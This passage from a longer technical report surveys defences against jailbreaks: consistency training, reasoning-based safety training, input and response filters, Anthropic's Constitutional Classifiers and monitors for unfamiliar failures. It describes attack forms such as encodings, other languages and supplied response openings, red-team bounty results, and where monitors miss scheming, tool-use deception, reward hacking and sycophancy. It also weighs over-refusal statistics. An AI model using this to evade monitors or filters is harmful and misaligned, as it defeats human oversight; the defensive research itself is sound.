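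Developers could close many gaps by making a model refuse anything unusual, but the model would also refuse many legitimate requests. Suppose the streaming service gets 10,000 questions in Welsh each month, 100 of which ask about endings. New training raises the refusal rate for those 100 from 60% to 95%, which prevents 35 more spoilers. If it also raises the refusal rate for the other 9,900 from 1% to 6%, the assistant refuses 495 more harmless questions. A developer might accept that trade-off when the harm is as serious as help with biological weapons, but not to protect film endings.

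Current tests make unnecessary refusals of encoded text easy to overlook. As Zhang and colleagues point out, tests of over-refusal use ordinary wording, so they miss harmless encoded requests, which studies of encoded text usually leave out too. A developer could train a model to refuse all encoded text and see better safety scores with no rise in measured over-refusal, even though users of the affected forms would notice the difference.

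However, making a model safer does not always require more over-refusal. In the curriculum experiments, over-refusal with the staged method stayed at or below about 1%, although the test used ordinary English prompts. The method's clearest drawback was that scores on a general knowledge test fell by one to three percentage points.

### Safety lost in later training

Many companies fine-tune a finished model for a particular job, which can weaken its refusals even when the new data is harmless. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama-2 model to summarise conversations, and its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it to write database queries raised the rate to 15.4%, and training on school mathematics raised it to 3.3%. None of the three tasks raised the Gemma model's rate above 2.9%, so the damage depends on the model as well as the task.

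Shallow safety training could explain why so little fine-tuning can do so much damage. If refusal depends on a few opening tokens, training that makes a model start its responses differently may remove most of the protection. To test this, Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning but penalized changes to the first five tokens much more strongly than changes to later ones. The Llama-2 model's rate of harmful responses rose only to 3.2% after training on summaries or database queries. It learned those two tasks almost as well as it had without the penalty, but its mathematics score was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

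Fine-tuning a model on data in a specific style can also make it more vulnerable to jailbreaks in that style, as Xiao et al. (2026) found in *When Style Breaks Safety*. Adding a small amount of safety data with the same mix of styles as the fine-tuning data preserved safety better than the other methods they tried. This is mismatched generalization on a small scale, because the fine-tuning data improved the models' handling of a style without teaching them to refuse in it.

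A developer who releases a model's parameters can't control what later users do with them, and those users may not have the original safety data or think to test whether the model refuses harmful requests. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model to summarise customer calls will probably check the summaries, but it has less reason to check how the model responds to harmful requests written in verse.

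### Impossibility results

Some researchers argue that no amount of safety training can remove every jailbreak. The best-known version is the theorem that Su and colleagues prove in *Mission Impossible*. It builds on their division of a prompt into a concept (its subject) and a query (its wording), and it rests on these assumptions:

- A new query can change how probable each possible response is, but not which responses are possible.
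- A pretrained model can produce the harmful responses that were in its training data, and safety training makes these less probable without eliminating them.
- By changing the query, an attacker can shift the model's probabilities towards harmful responses by up to some fixed amount, ε.

A prompt counts as a jailbreak if the total probability of harmful responses reaches a threshold, p. Su and colleagues prove that the chance that a successful prompt exists within the attacker's reach is at least

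1 − γₛ × (1 − Φ)

Here Φ is a number between 0 and 1 that increases with the attacker's power ε and with the number of possible harmful responses. The other term, γₛ, measures how strongly training concentrates models in the region that is safe even from this attacker, relative to an even spread over all possible behaviour.

Suppose Φ is 0.9. If γₛ is 1, the attacker has at least a 90% chance of success. If γₛ is 5, the chance is at least 50%, and if it is 10 or more, there is no guarantee. Safety training is meant to make γₛ large, and Su and colleagues do not measure it for any real model. Their conclusion that jailbreaks are unavoidable therefore depends on training not making γₛ too large.

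According to one theoretical argument, safety training is unlikely to close the gaps because a harmful request has an enormous number of possible harmful answers and developers can write only a limited number of safe ones. But a model doesn't need many different refusals to be safe, since it could give nearly all the probability to a single one. Its safety depends on how far a rewording can shift that probability, which the theorem behind the argument assumes rather than derives.

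The theorem also gives little indication of how difficult or dangerous a jailbreak would be in practice. It shows that a suitable prompt probably exists, but not how long it would take to find. If p is 0.001, a prompt counts as a jailbreak even when the model refuses it 999 times in 1,000, and the one harmful answer might be wrong. Su and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including that they consider only single prompts and treat the line between harmful and harmless as fixed.

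Wang and colleagues point out that the set of possible prompts is unbounded, so fine-tuning on a finite list of jailbreaks can't guarantee that a model will refuse all the others. The same reasoning applies to a filter that learns from a finite list of examples. But the level of risk can vary widely among models that lack this guarantee, from failing on one unfamiliar rewording in five to failing on one in a million.

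Su and colleagues used their analysis to improve safety training. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps some harmful responses possible, because the starting model would have given them. For harmful prompts, they instead penalized the trained model for moving away from the starting model's responses to a safer version of the prompt. The average success rate across plain requests and ten kinds of attack fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. The model scored 6.6 out of 10 for helpfulness in conversation, compared with 6.8 after ordinary training.

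## Training a model to respond the same way whatever the wording

A developer usually closes a gap by adding refusals in the form that exposed it, such as another language or, for the streaming service's assistant, a formal letter. Training for invariance instead aims to make the model respond to an altered request as it does to the plain one. The model's own response to the plain request is the target, so the developer doesn't have to write one. If the assistant refuses to reveal the ending but names the director when asked plainly, it should do the same when asked in a formal letter.

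Consistency training refers to methods that train a model to respond the same way to a request however it is worded. It is similar to adding training examples, because the developer still needs pairs of plain and altered requests, and someone still has to think of the alterations. The main difference is where the target response comes from.

### Matching the output

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a model to respond the same way however a prompt is worded. The experiments used four of Google's open Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models and its commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now superseded.

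The output-level method is called bias-augmented consistency training, because Chua and colleagues first used it against biases such as sycophancy. The developer saves the model's response to each plain request, then fine-tunes the model to give that same response to the altered request.

Suppose the plain request is "How does the film end?" and the altered request is "Dear Sir or Madam, I should be grateful to learn how the film concludes." The assistant responds to the plain request with "I'm sorry, I can't discuss endings." At first, the probability that it gives the same reply to the altered request is 2%. The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, or about 3.9. If training raises the probability to 90%, the loss falls to about 0.1.

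Fresh responses also avoid stale training data. Developers often reuse responses that people or older models wrote for an earlier project. These can teach the model an outdated policy, such as refusing to discuss the endings of very old films when the streaming service now allows it. Responses from an older model can also pass on that model's weaknesses.

The evidence that stale data harms a model is mixed. In the sycophancy experiments, training Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its score on a general knowledge test from 90.3% to 66.4%, while training on Gemini's own responses left the score at 89.1%. In the jailbreak experiments, the stale responses, which came from the previous generation of Google's models, sometimes gave better results than fresh ones.

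### Matching internal activity

Irpan and colleagues introduced the activation-level method, activation consistency training. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. The method trains the model so that its activations on the altered request come close to those on the plain one:

loss = average of ‖activations on altered request − activations on plain request‖²

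The average covers all layers and the token positions that the two requests share. The plain activations come from a frozen copy of the model, so training can't reduce the loss by changing them. If a token's activations were two numbers, (2, 1) for the plain question and (0, 2) for the letter, the squared distance would be 2² + 1² = 5. Moving the letter's activations to (1.5, 1.2) would reduce it to 0.29.

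Before training any model this way, the researchers checked whether matching activations would help. They copied a small model's activations on plain questions into its processing of questions that suggested a wrong answer. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without copying. When they copied activations at a single layer, it avoided the suggested answer only 65% of the time.

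Training on all token positions made the model's behaviour diverge, so the researchers trained only on the identical tokens at the end of both prompts. For the question and the letter, those tokens would be little more than the markers that close the user's message.

### Jailbreaks and over-refusal

For the jailbreak experiments, the researchers altered each harmful request in several ways. They paired each plain request with an altered version and kept the pair only if the model refused the plain one and answered the altered one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. They compared the two methods with direct preference optimization, using the response to the plain request as the preferred response and the response to the altered request as the rejected one. They also tried fine-tuning on an older model's responses.

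The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain harmful requests, and the other two columns cover harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | ClearHarm, attack success rate | WildguardTest, attack success rate | XSTest, harmless requests answered | WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
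| Output-level consistency | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation-level consistency | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Direct preference optimization | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Older model's responses | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The output-level method stopped most of the attacks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. The two harmless sets have only 86 and 105 requests, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Refusal of harmless requests was less of a problem for Gemma 3 27B. The success rate of attacks on it in ClearHarm fell from 76.4% to 11.0%, and it answered as many XSTest requests as before.

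The over-refusal probably arose because every target response in this training set was a refusal, as in the one-sided Singlish data. Invariance itself doesn't favour refusing. The researchers left out harmless examples to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding some would reduce over-refusal.

Irpan and colleagues speculate that the output-level method did better on jailbreaks because the activation-level method taught the model to recognise unsafe requests precisely but to miss many of them. The activation-level loss also applies to few tokens when an alteration changes the end of a request. The two methods seem to work differently. In Gemma 3 4B, output-level training pushed the activations on plain and altered requests further apart, while activation-level training barely reduced the output-level loss. Using both on Gemini 2.5 Flash gave about the same result as the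 output-level method alone.

### A different result for reasoning models

The ranking may not hold for reasoning models. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) tested both methods on five open-weight reasoning models. Against a fixed set of rewritten requests, the activation-level method kept the attack success rate at 4% or less on four of the five. The researchers then trained an attacking model separately against each defended model. The attacker succeeded almost every time against models with neither defence, but almost never against three of the models with activation-level training. The output-level method was much less reliable against this attacker, although the two methods were about equal on gpt-oss-20b.

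Output-level training has to reproduce a whole reasoning trace, which can run to thousands of tokens. The activation-level loss applied to about six tokens just before the reasoning began, however long the reasoning was. Irpan and colleagues switched off reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash, so this difference could explain the reversal. But Shah and colleagues also used only about 100 harmful pairs per model and added 100 harmless requests, and either change could have affected the ranking.

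Their pairs are closer to prompt rewriting than most of the earlier ones. The 2025 study typically kept a request's original wording and added text around it. In their pairs, a model had rewritten the whole request, and the two versions shared no closing words.

### Training on the model's own attempts

In the output-level method, the developer collects the target responses once, before training begins. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this teaches a model to memorise the surface of those responses. In their method, the model writes a new response to the altered request at every step. A frozen copy, which has only the plain request, then scores each token of that response:

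difference = log(probability under the model, given the altered request) − log(probability under the frozen copy, given the plain request)

Suppose the assistant starts its reply to the letter with "The", on the way to giving away the ending. That token has a probability of 0.5 under the assistant and 0.01 under the frozen copy, so the difference in log probability is log 50, or about 3.9. If the assistant starts with "Sorry", the probabilities might be 0.3 and 0.9, for a difference of about −1.1. Training makes tokens with a positive difference less likely and tokens with a negative difference more likely. This corrects mistakes the assistant currently makes, and nobody has to supply an example response.

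On-policy training and the output-level method both stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks on three open models. On-policy training also kept the attack success rate near zero against an attacker trained on each defended model. The paper's figures for the output-level method are inconsistent. The abstract gives an average defence rate of 87%, but the results section gives an average attack success rate of about 5%, with 12% for the worst of the three models. The advantage of on-policy training could therefore be fairly small.

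The two methods differed more in their effect on other abilities. Output-level jailbreak training reduced gpt-oss-20b to single-digit scores on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following, while on-policy training preserved much of its ability. After sycophancy training, the same model lost 15 to 35 points with the output-level method and no more than about 7 with the on-policy method. For other combinations of model and task, the differences were often within the margin of error.

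Some of the damage may come from the training settings. For jailbreaks, the output-level runs used ten times the learning rate of the on-policy runs, and a high learning rate can itself harm a model's abilities. Irpan and colleagues found no comparable collapse with the output-level method. On-policy training is slower because the model has to write new responses throughout training. The three on-policy jailbreak runs took about 16 hours, while the output-level ones took about 20 minutes. Han and colleagues did not test the activation-level method, so their results don't show which of the newer methods is better.

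### Gains on threats outside the training data

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether training against one problem also helps with others. They compared four places in a model where training can enforce agreement: the output, the activations that pass from layer to layer, and the attention and MLP components inside each layer. Attention determines how much each token draws on the others, while the MLP transforms each token's representation separately.

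The best place to train for consistency, in the model's internal activity or in its output, depended on the threat. The three internal methods worked well against sycophancy, where a misleading cue appears in the prompt. They did not help when an attacker supplied the opening words of the model's response, because they match internal activity on the prompt. Output-level training eliminated the effect of that attack.

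The researchers then trained Gemma 3 27B against one threat at a time and tested it on four. "Frustration" refers to responses that resemble distress after a user repeatedly rejects the model's work. A judge model scored these responses from 0 to 10. The last column gives the increase in harmful answers when an attacker supplies their opening words.

| Trained against | Sycophancy (untrained model = 1) | Jailbreak success rate | Frustration score | Increase from supplied opening |
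|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Sycophancy, matching the MLP | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Jailbreaks, matching the output | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Frustration, matching the output | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Training against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy, although the data contained no sycophancy prompts. But training against frustration raised the jailbreak success rate from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

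Jailbreak training did not reduce jailbreaks in this comparison, even though Irpan and colleagues got a large reduction from the output-level method on a model of the same family and size. The outcome evidently depends on the training data and settings as well as the method. The table covers only one model, so the pattern of transfer could differ in others.

### Whether matching adds anything to variety

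These gains could also come from training on more varied requests alone. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tested this on ordinary tasks, mostly classification and short answers. They trained four small open models on 48 datasets, each with several wordings of the same task, and tested them on 11 datasets from new kinds of task. Some runs only varied the wording, while others added a term to the loss that rewarded similar outputs or similar internal activity across wordings.

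Adding extra terms to the training loss mostly worked no better than simply training on varied wordings. The simplest effective method was to use only one wording in each batch, the group of examples used for a single update. In Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the average score on the worst wording from 0.21 to 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match with the expected answer. When a batch mixed all the wordings of an example, they pushed 57% to 64% of the parameters in conflicting directions.

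The loss term for similar outputs made the Llama models' outputs more alike on data close to the training set, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. With every method, the gap between the best and worst wording was still 40% to 57% of performance.

These were not safety tests, and the models learned from correct answers instead of their own responses to plain requests. The researchers did not tune every added term for every model. Still, the study is a reason to compare consistency training with training on an equally varied set of ordinary refusals before crediting any improvement to the matching itself.

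### Reasoning about a request before answering

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to two requests without requiring it to work out why they are alike. Another approach trains the model to reason about what a request means before it answers. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024, teaches a model to reason through a written safety policy first. If the streaming assistant begins by writing "The customer wants to know the ending", it can base its refusal on that sentence, which would be much the same whether the request came as a letter, a rhyme or a question in Welsh.

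This helps only if the model reads the request correctly and acts on its conclusion. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, found that about 15% of the failures after such training combined sound reasoning with an unsafe answer, or the reverse. They changed direct preference optimization to score the reasoning and the answer separately and to give more weight to whichever part differed more in harmfulness between the two paired responses. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 2 7B, an old model that had no safety training beforehand.

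| Training | Writing styles | Persuasion | Encodings | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 18.7% | 0.7% | 60.5% |
| Example refusals | 31.9% | 9.7% | 2.7% | 50.3% |
| Example refusals with reasoning | 11.3% | 7.6% | 0.1% | 7.8% |
| Example refusals, then ordinary preference training | 5.8% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 26.4% |
| Refusals with reasoning, then weighted preference training | 4.7% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 4.1% |

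Reasoning made the most difference in other languages, where ordinary example refusals had helped little. The advantage was smaller in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, where ordinary preference training reduced the rate in other languages to 1.8% and the weighted version to 1.4%.

The encoding results show little about coverage, because the model probably could not decode the requests. The preference data came from a public collection of adversarial prompts, so some of the writing styles and kinds of persuasion may have been familiar. The main comparison measured general ability but not over-refusal.

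A model may also reason too little about safety when a request is complicated. *RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning concerned safety. For the most complex harmful requests, the share was 24.8% when the model refused and 6.4% when it answered. This doesn't show that more safety reasoning causes refusals, since a model that is about to refuse is likely to write more about safety anyway.

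RAPO trains a model to start with a safety assessment and rewards it for matching the detail of the assessment to the complexity of the request. A second reward favours refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 62.3% to 7.4%, compared with 38.5% when training used only the second reward and skipped the initial training in the assessment format. The model answered 90.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 99.2%, and lost about three points on a general knowledge test.

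Most of the harmful prompts in RAPO's reinforcement learning stage came from the project that produced WildJailbreak, so the WildJailbreak test is close to the training data. On altered requests from another benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 16.6% to 2.7%. Two programs that adapted their prompts to the defended model still succeeded on 17% and 19% of requests when that model was the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

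### The model must already refuse the plain request

Consistency training can't teach a refusal that the model doesn't already give. If the streaming assistant refuses 90% of plain questions about endings and 50% of letters that ask for them, perfect consistency would raise the refusal rate for letters to 90%. For the remaining 10% of questions, it would teach the assistant to give away the ending in reply to letters too. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by removing requests that the model did not refuse when asked plainly. This filtering requires a reliable way to identify harmful responses.

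In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to misbehave in particular ways and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In models that were already sycophantic, sycophancy rose by an average of 18.8 percentage points with the activation-level method and 10.0 with the output-level one. But both methods cut reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, by about 50 points.

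The researchers suggest that consistency training strengthens bad behavior that is stable across wordings and weakens bad behavior that varies with the wording. If so, a model that reliably answers some kind of harmful request would be a poor candidate for consistency training. Scores on a separate test of harmful compliance also rose in 489 of 494 runs, though the average score was still low, at 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1.

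### Known alterations and nearby tests

Developers can build the pairs only from alterations they already know. To test whether the training carries over to others, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained models on one kind of misleading cue and tested them on five others. The output-level method reduced sycophancy on the new cues in Llama 3.1 8B. In gpt-oss-20b, it produced no clear reduction on average and made the model more susceptible to one kind of cue.

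This training also made both models less likely to mention a cue that had changed their answer, because the target responses came from prompts without the cue and so never mentioned it. If a model leaves the cue out, someone who reads its reasoning to find out what influenced the answer would miss it.

Imran and colleagues instead train the model to match only how often a behaviour occurs with and without a cue. Suppose a model picks the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. Training rewards responses to the cued question that bring the 40% closer to 5%, and the model can still mention the cue. On the new cues, this reduced sycophancy in both models without making them less likely to mention the cue. The study did not test jailbreaks.

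Tests of jailbreak defences often use prompts similar in form to those used in training. Irpan and colleagues mixed jailbreaks from the training data with new ones and reported one combined rate. Han and colleagues kept the harmful test requests out of training, but the rewritten versions in their fixed test came from the same kind of automatic rewriting as the training pairs. Their trained attacker was a harder test, but it generated its own rewordings and may never have used an unfamiliar language or notation.

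## Filters and monitors around the model

Consistency training changes how the model responds. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add separate checks around it, which may catch a reworded request that the model fails to refuse.

### Four places to check

The streaming service could have a program translate every question into plain English before the model receives it, because the assistant's safety training covers that form best. This input standardisation works on rewordings that a program can undo, such as another language or a simple code. Li and colleagues found that restating encoded requests in English can sharply reduce harmful answers. The method does not help with a formal letter or a change of tense, which are already in plain English. It also makes the customer wait for the translation, and a bad translation can make a harmless question look like a forbidden one.

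A request filter is a classifier, often a small language model, that labels each request safe or unsafe. It can catch reworded unsafe requests if it recognises them, and it adds little delay if it runs while the model starts its response. However, it has to predict the answer's content from the request, so it may block a customer's harmless question, such as where a film crew shot the last scene.

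The wording of the customer's request affects a response filter less than it affects a request filter. A summary of the last scene reveals the ending whether the question came in Welsh, in verse or in a formal letter, as long as the filter can read the summary. Checking the whole response before releasing it makes the customer wait. Some filters instead score the text as the model produces it and cut it off when the score gets too high, so a false alarm can end a harmless answer mid-sentence.

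Account monitoring looks for patterns over days or weeks, so it targets repeated attempts rather than any particular wording. Suppose each reworded question has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of raising a flag, and the service suspends an account after ten flags. On average, suspension comes after about 200 questions, by which point the chance of at least one success is about 18%, compared with 63% for someone who can ask 1,000 questions. Monitoring does not delay the model's answers, but it acts only after they have been given. It would also suspend a heavy user whose harmless questions raise a flag 0.5% of the time, after about 2,000 questions.

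Layers help most when they fail on different requests. The assistant might give away the ending in response to 10% of Welsh questions, and the response filter might miss 10% of answers that give it away. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the ending gets through on only 1% of Welsh questions. But if the assistant and the filter both learned mainly from English, the filter may miss most of the same cases, and the rate could be close to 10%. False alarms also accumulate, so three filters that each block 1% of harmless questions can together block up to 3%.

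### Filters have coverage gaps too

Most filters are themselves trained models, so they can have the same gaps as the model they guard. Wei and colleagues' argument for safety-capability parity implies that a filter less capable than the model will miss requests that the model can interpret.

*SEALGuard* (Shan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well filters block unsafe and jailbreak prompts in English and nine Southeast Asian languages, using a benchmark of about 266,000 safe, unsafe and jailbreak prompts. LlamaGuard, an open filter trained mainly on English, blocked 59% of unsafe prompts in English and 50% across the languages. OpenAI's moderation tool blocked 60% in English and 29% across the languages. LlamaGuard blocked 41% of multilingual jailbreak prompts, and OpenAI's tool blocked 22%.

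The researchers then fine-tuned a Southeast Asian language model of about the same size as LlamaGuard to act as a filter. It blocked 97% of the unsafe and jailbreak prompts, and 99% of the prompts it blocked were unsafe. Size therefore can't explain LlamaGuard's weakness. Knowing the languages was also not enough without fine-tuning. The same model scored 26% on F1, a measure that combines the two rates above, before fine-tuning and 98% afterwards.

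The 97% comes from the researchers' own benchmark, so it doesn't show how well the filter would handle a Southeast Asian language beyond the nine in the benchmark or an unfamiliar kind of jailbreak. LlamaGuard also missed 41% of the unsafe English prompts, which means much of its shortfall was unrelated to language.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Synthetic data is a cheaper way to widen a filter's coverage than collecting examples in every language. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes request and response filters that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the company's early experiments, the protection gained by training the model itself on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code.

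The researchers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, with high-school chemistry among the permitted ones. A model without safety training writes requests and responses in each category. Other programs then translate the examples, paraphrase them or combine several changes, while the labels stay the same. If the streaming service put 100 questions about endings into every combination of 20 languages and five styles, it would have 10,000 labelled examples. Anthropic altered harmless examples as well as harmful ones, because a filter trained only on harmful Welsh text might learn to block all Welsh text.

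At a fixed rate of false alarms, filters trained with more kinds of alteration generally caught more jailbreak attempts of kinds they had not been trained on. More training data and larger filters also helped. For request filters, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar attempts narrowed as the filter grew, which fits the argument that a filter needs to be about as capable as the model.

Sharma and colleagues ran two main tests. In the first, they invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Participants were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten test questions. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. When the researchers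 required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no participant got more than six answers, even across all of their own reports.

One report at first looked like a complete success, but the filter had flagged the text, and an error in the surrounding software had let it keep sending text briefly afterward. A test of the filter alone would have missed the error.

The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use and would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The second test, limited to chemical weapons, used smaller filters with a larger list of permitted content. The researchers ran them against 5,681 automatically generated jailbreak attempts that used alterations absent from the training data. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% of attempts succeeded without filters and fewer than 5% succeeded with them. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the filters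 raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, though the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

No single system passed both tests. The one that withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to break it was unusable. The researchers tested the usable system only against a fixed set of attempts, and they chose its blocking thresholds using the same collection of jailbreaks that the test set came from, which may have made the result look slightly better.

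In a smaller comparison, the researchers ran a sample of the participants' prompts with different safeguards switched on. The success rate was 14% with the model's safety training alone, 2% with a request filter added, and 0.5% with both filters. A model with no safety training answered only about 16% of the prompts, probably because many had drifted away from the original questions.

### The 2026 successor

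Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate filters with one that assesses each response together with the request that prompted it. The new filter had more context but needed 50% more compute, so most of their later work went into reducing the compute required.

Their solution was to check exchanges in two stages. The first stage uses little computation to screen every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger filter. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation but does not block anyone, so that stage can be oversensitive. If the larger filter uses 100 units of computation per exchange and receives 5.5% of the traffic, the average across all exchanges is 5.5 units plus whatever the first stage uses.

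In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which turns a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activity into a score. This adds almost no computation because the model has to produce that activity anyway. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the probe's score with the larger filter's.

A probe also helps with the parity problem, because it uses the guarded model's own internal representation of the text. But when Li and colleagues applied a similar classifier, trained on plain English, to an artificial notation, it separated harmful from harmless requests much less well, so a probe probably needs varied training data too. Cunningham and colleagues found that the verdicts of the probe and a separate filter agreed less than the verdicts of two separate filters. Combining the probe with a filter therefore worked better than combining two filters.

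The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as a serious failure if it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious failures found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
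| Small filter, then larger filter | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger filter | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the lower cost. The last system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the first system cost about as much as the 2025 filters.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious failure. At the first system's failure rate, the same number of attempts would produce about 3.7 serious failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds. No tester got adequate answers to all eight questions from the final system. However, experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and substantial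 effort.

The paper contrasts the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate from 2025, but its own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests. Most of the improvement therefore came before the new design. The 0.05% figure comes from running the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would refuse 500 of them, or one in 2,000.

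These filters cover only the weapons in their constitution. For fraud or harassment, a developer would need other filters or would have to rely on the model's refusals. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's safeguards have a similar two-stage structure, in which the first stage checks whether a conversation is about biology.

### Failures that nobody trained for

Developers can test a filter on unfamiliar attacks only if they know what was in its training data, which is hard to know for commercial filters because they are trained on very large collections of safety data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own on about 85,000 conversations labeled safe or unsafe. They deliberately left out seven kinds of failure: jailbreaks, two kinds of deception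 about the use of software tools, insecure code, scheming, extreme sycophancy, and attempts to control the user. A judge model checked samples of the data and found few signs of the excluded failures.

Each monitor's threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. At that threshold, the filter built on a 9-billion-parameter model caught 90.8% of failures of the kinds it had trained on, but an average of only 31.3% for the kinds excluded from its training. Among the excluded kinds, the rate ranged from 82.7% for controlling behaviour to zero for insecure code.

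The researchers then added detectors that flag unfamiliar conversations rather than unsafe ones. One uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a model trained on safe conversations. If that model gives each token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, and less probable text scores higher. Because perplexity averages over all the tokens, a few odd ones in a long conversation barely change it.

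The other detector uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the model's internal activity during a conversation lies from the average for safe conversations, relative to the usual spread. Suppose two uncorrelated features have averages of 10 and 5 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A new conversation with values of 12 and 7 is two units above average on both, but that is one standard deviation on the first feature and four on the second. The distance is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1, and nearly all of it comes from the second feature.

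A combined monitor adds the filter's score to a multiple of the detector's score. The researchers chose the largest multiple that did not reduce detection of the familiar failures, so they did not use the excluded failures for tuning.

| Monitor | Familiar failures caught | Jailbreaks caught | Average for the seven excluded kinds | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 90.8% | 46.3% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
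| Filter and perplexity | 91.1% | 61.1% | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| Filter and distance | 91.3% | 64.7% | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Filter and both detectors | 91.1% | 70.0% | 39.2% | 97.8% |

The detectors helped most with jailbreaks. In another model family, the best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model did at least as well as a standalone filter with about 20 times as many parameters. But the best monitors missed more than half of the excluded failures, and none caught 20% of the insecure code or of either kind of deception about tools.

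The last column shows false alarms on 500 harmless conversations that the researchers machine-translated into Swahili. The distance detector caused the monitor to flag nearly all of them, so a service that blocked everything its monitor flagged would be useless to Swahili speakers. When the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, false alarms dropped to 7.6%, and the monitor still caught as many failures on average as before. This fix requires little data, but 7.6% is still well above the 1% for ordinary conversations, and a developer would have to notice the problem separately in each language. The filter alone flagged none of the harmless Swahili conversations, but it might also miss harmful ones, which the benchmark doesn't include.

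Feng and colleagues also tested whether more varied training data would make the detectors unnecessary. Some kinds of failure resemble each other, so a simple comparison would mislead. For instance, training on one form of deception about tools helped with the other. For each kind of failure, they therefore compared six filters, each trained on one of the other six kinds, with a single filter trained on all six. A conversation counted as caught by the six filters if any of them flagged it. Both arrangements benefit from resemblances between kinds, so any advantage for the single filter would have to come from the variety of its training data.

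The single filter did much better on scheming and hidden tool use, but about the same on most of the other kinds. The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone. But the comparison may understate the value of variety. Each of the six filters mistakenly flags 1% of ordinary safe conversations, so the group could flag up to 6%, while the single filter flags 1%.

Most of these tests concern new kinds of misbehaviour, whereas prompt rewriting puts a familiar harmful request into a new form, so the jailbreak and Swahili results are the most relevant. They suggest that a monitor can catch more unfamiliar attacks by treating unfamiliarity as a warning sign, but that many of the false alarms will fall on people who write in uncommon forms unless the developer includes harmless examples of those forms.

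### Deployed safeguards in 2026

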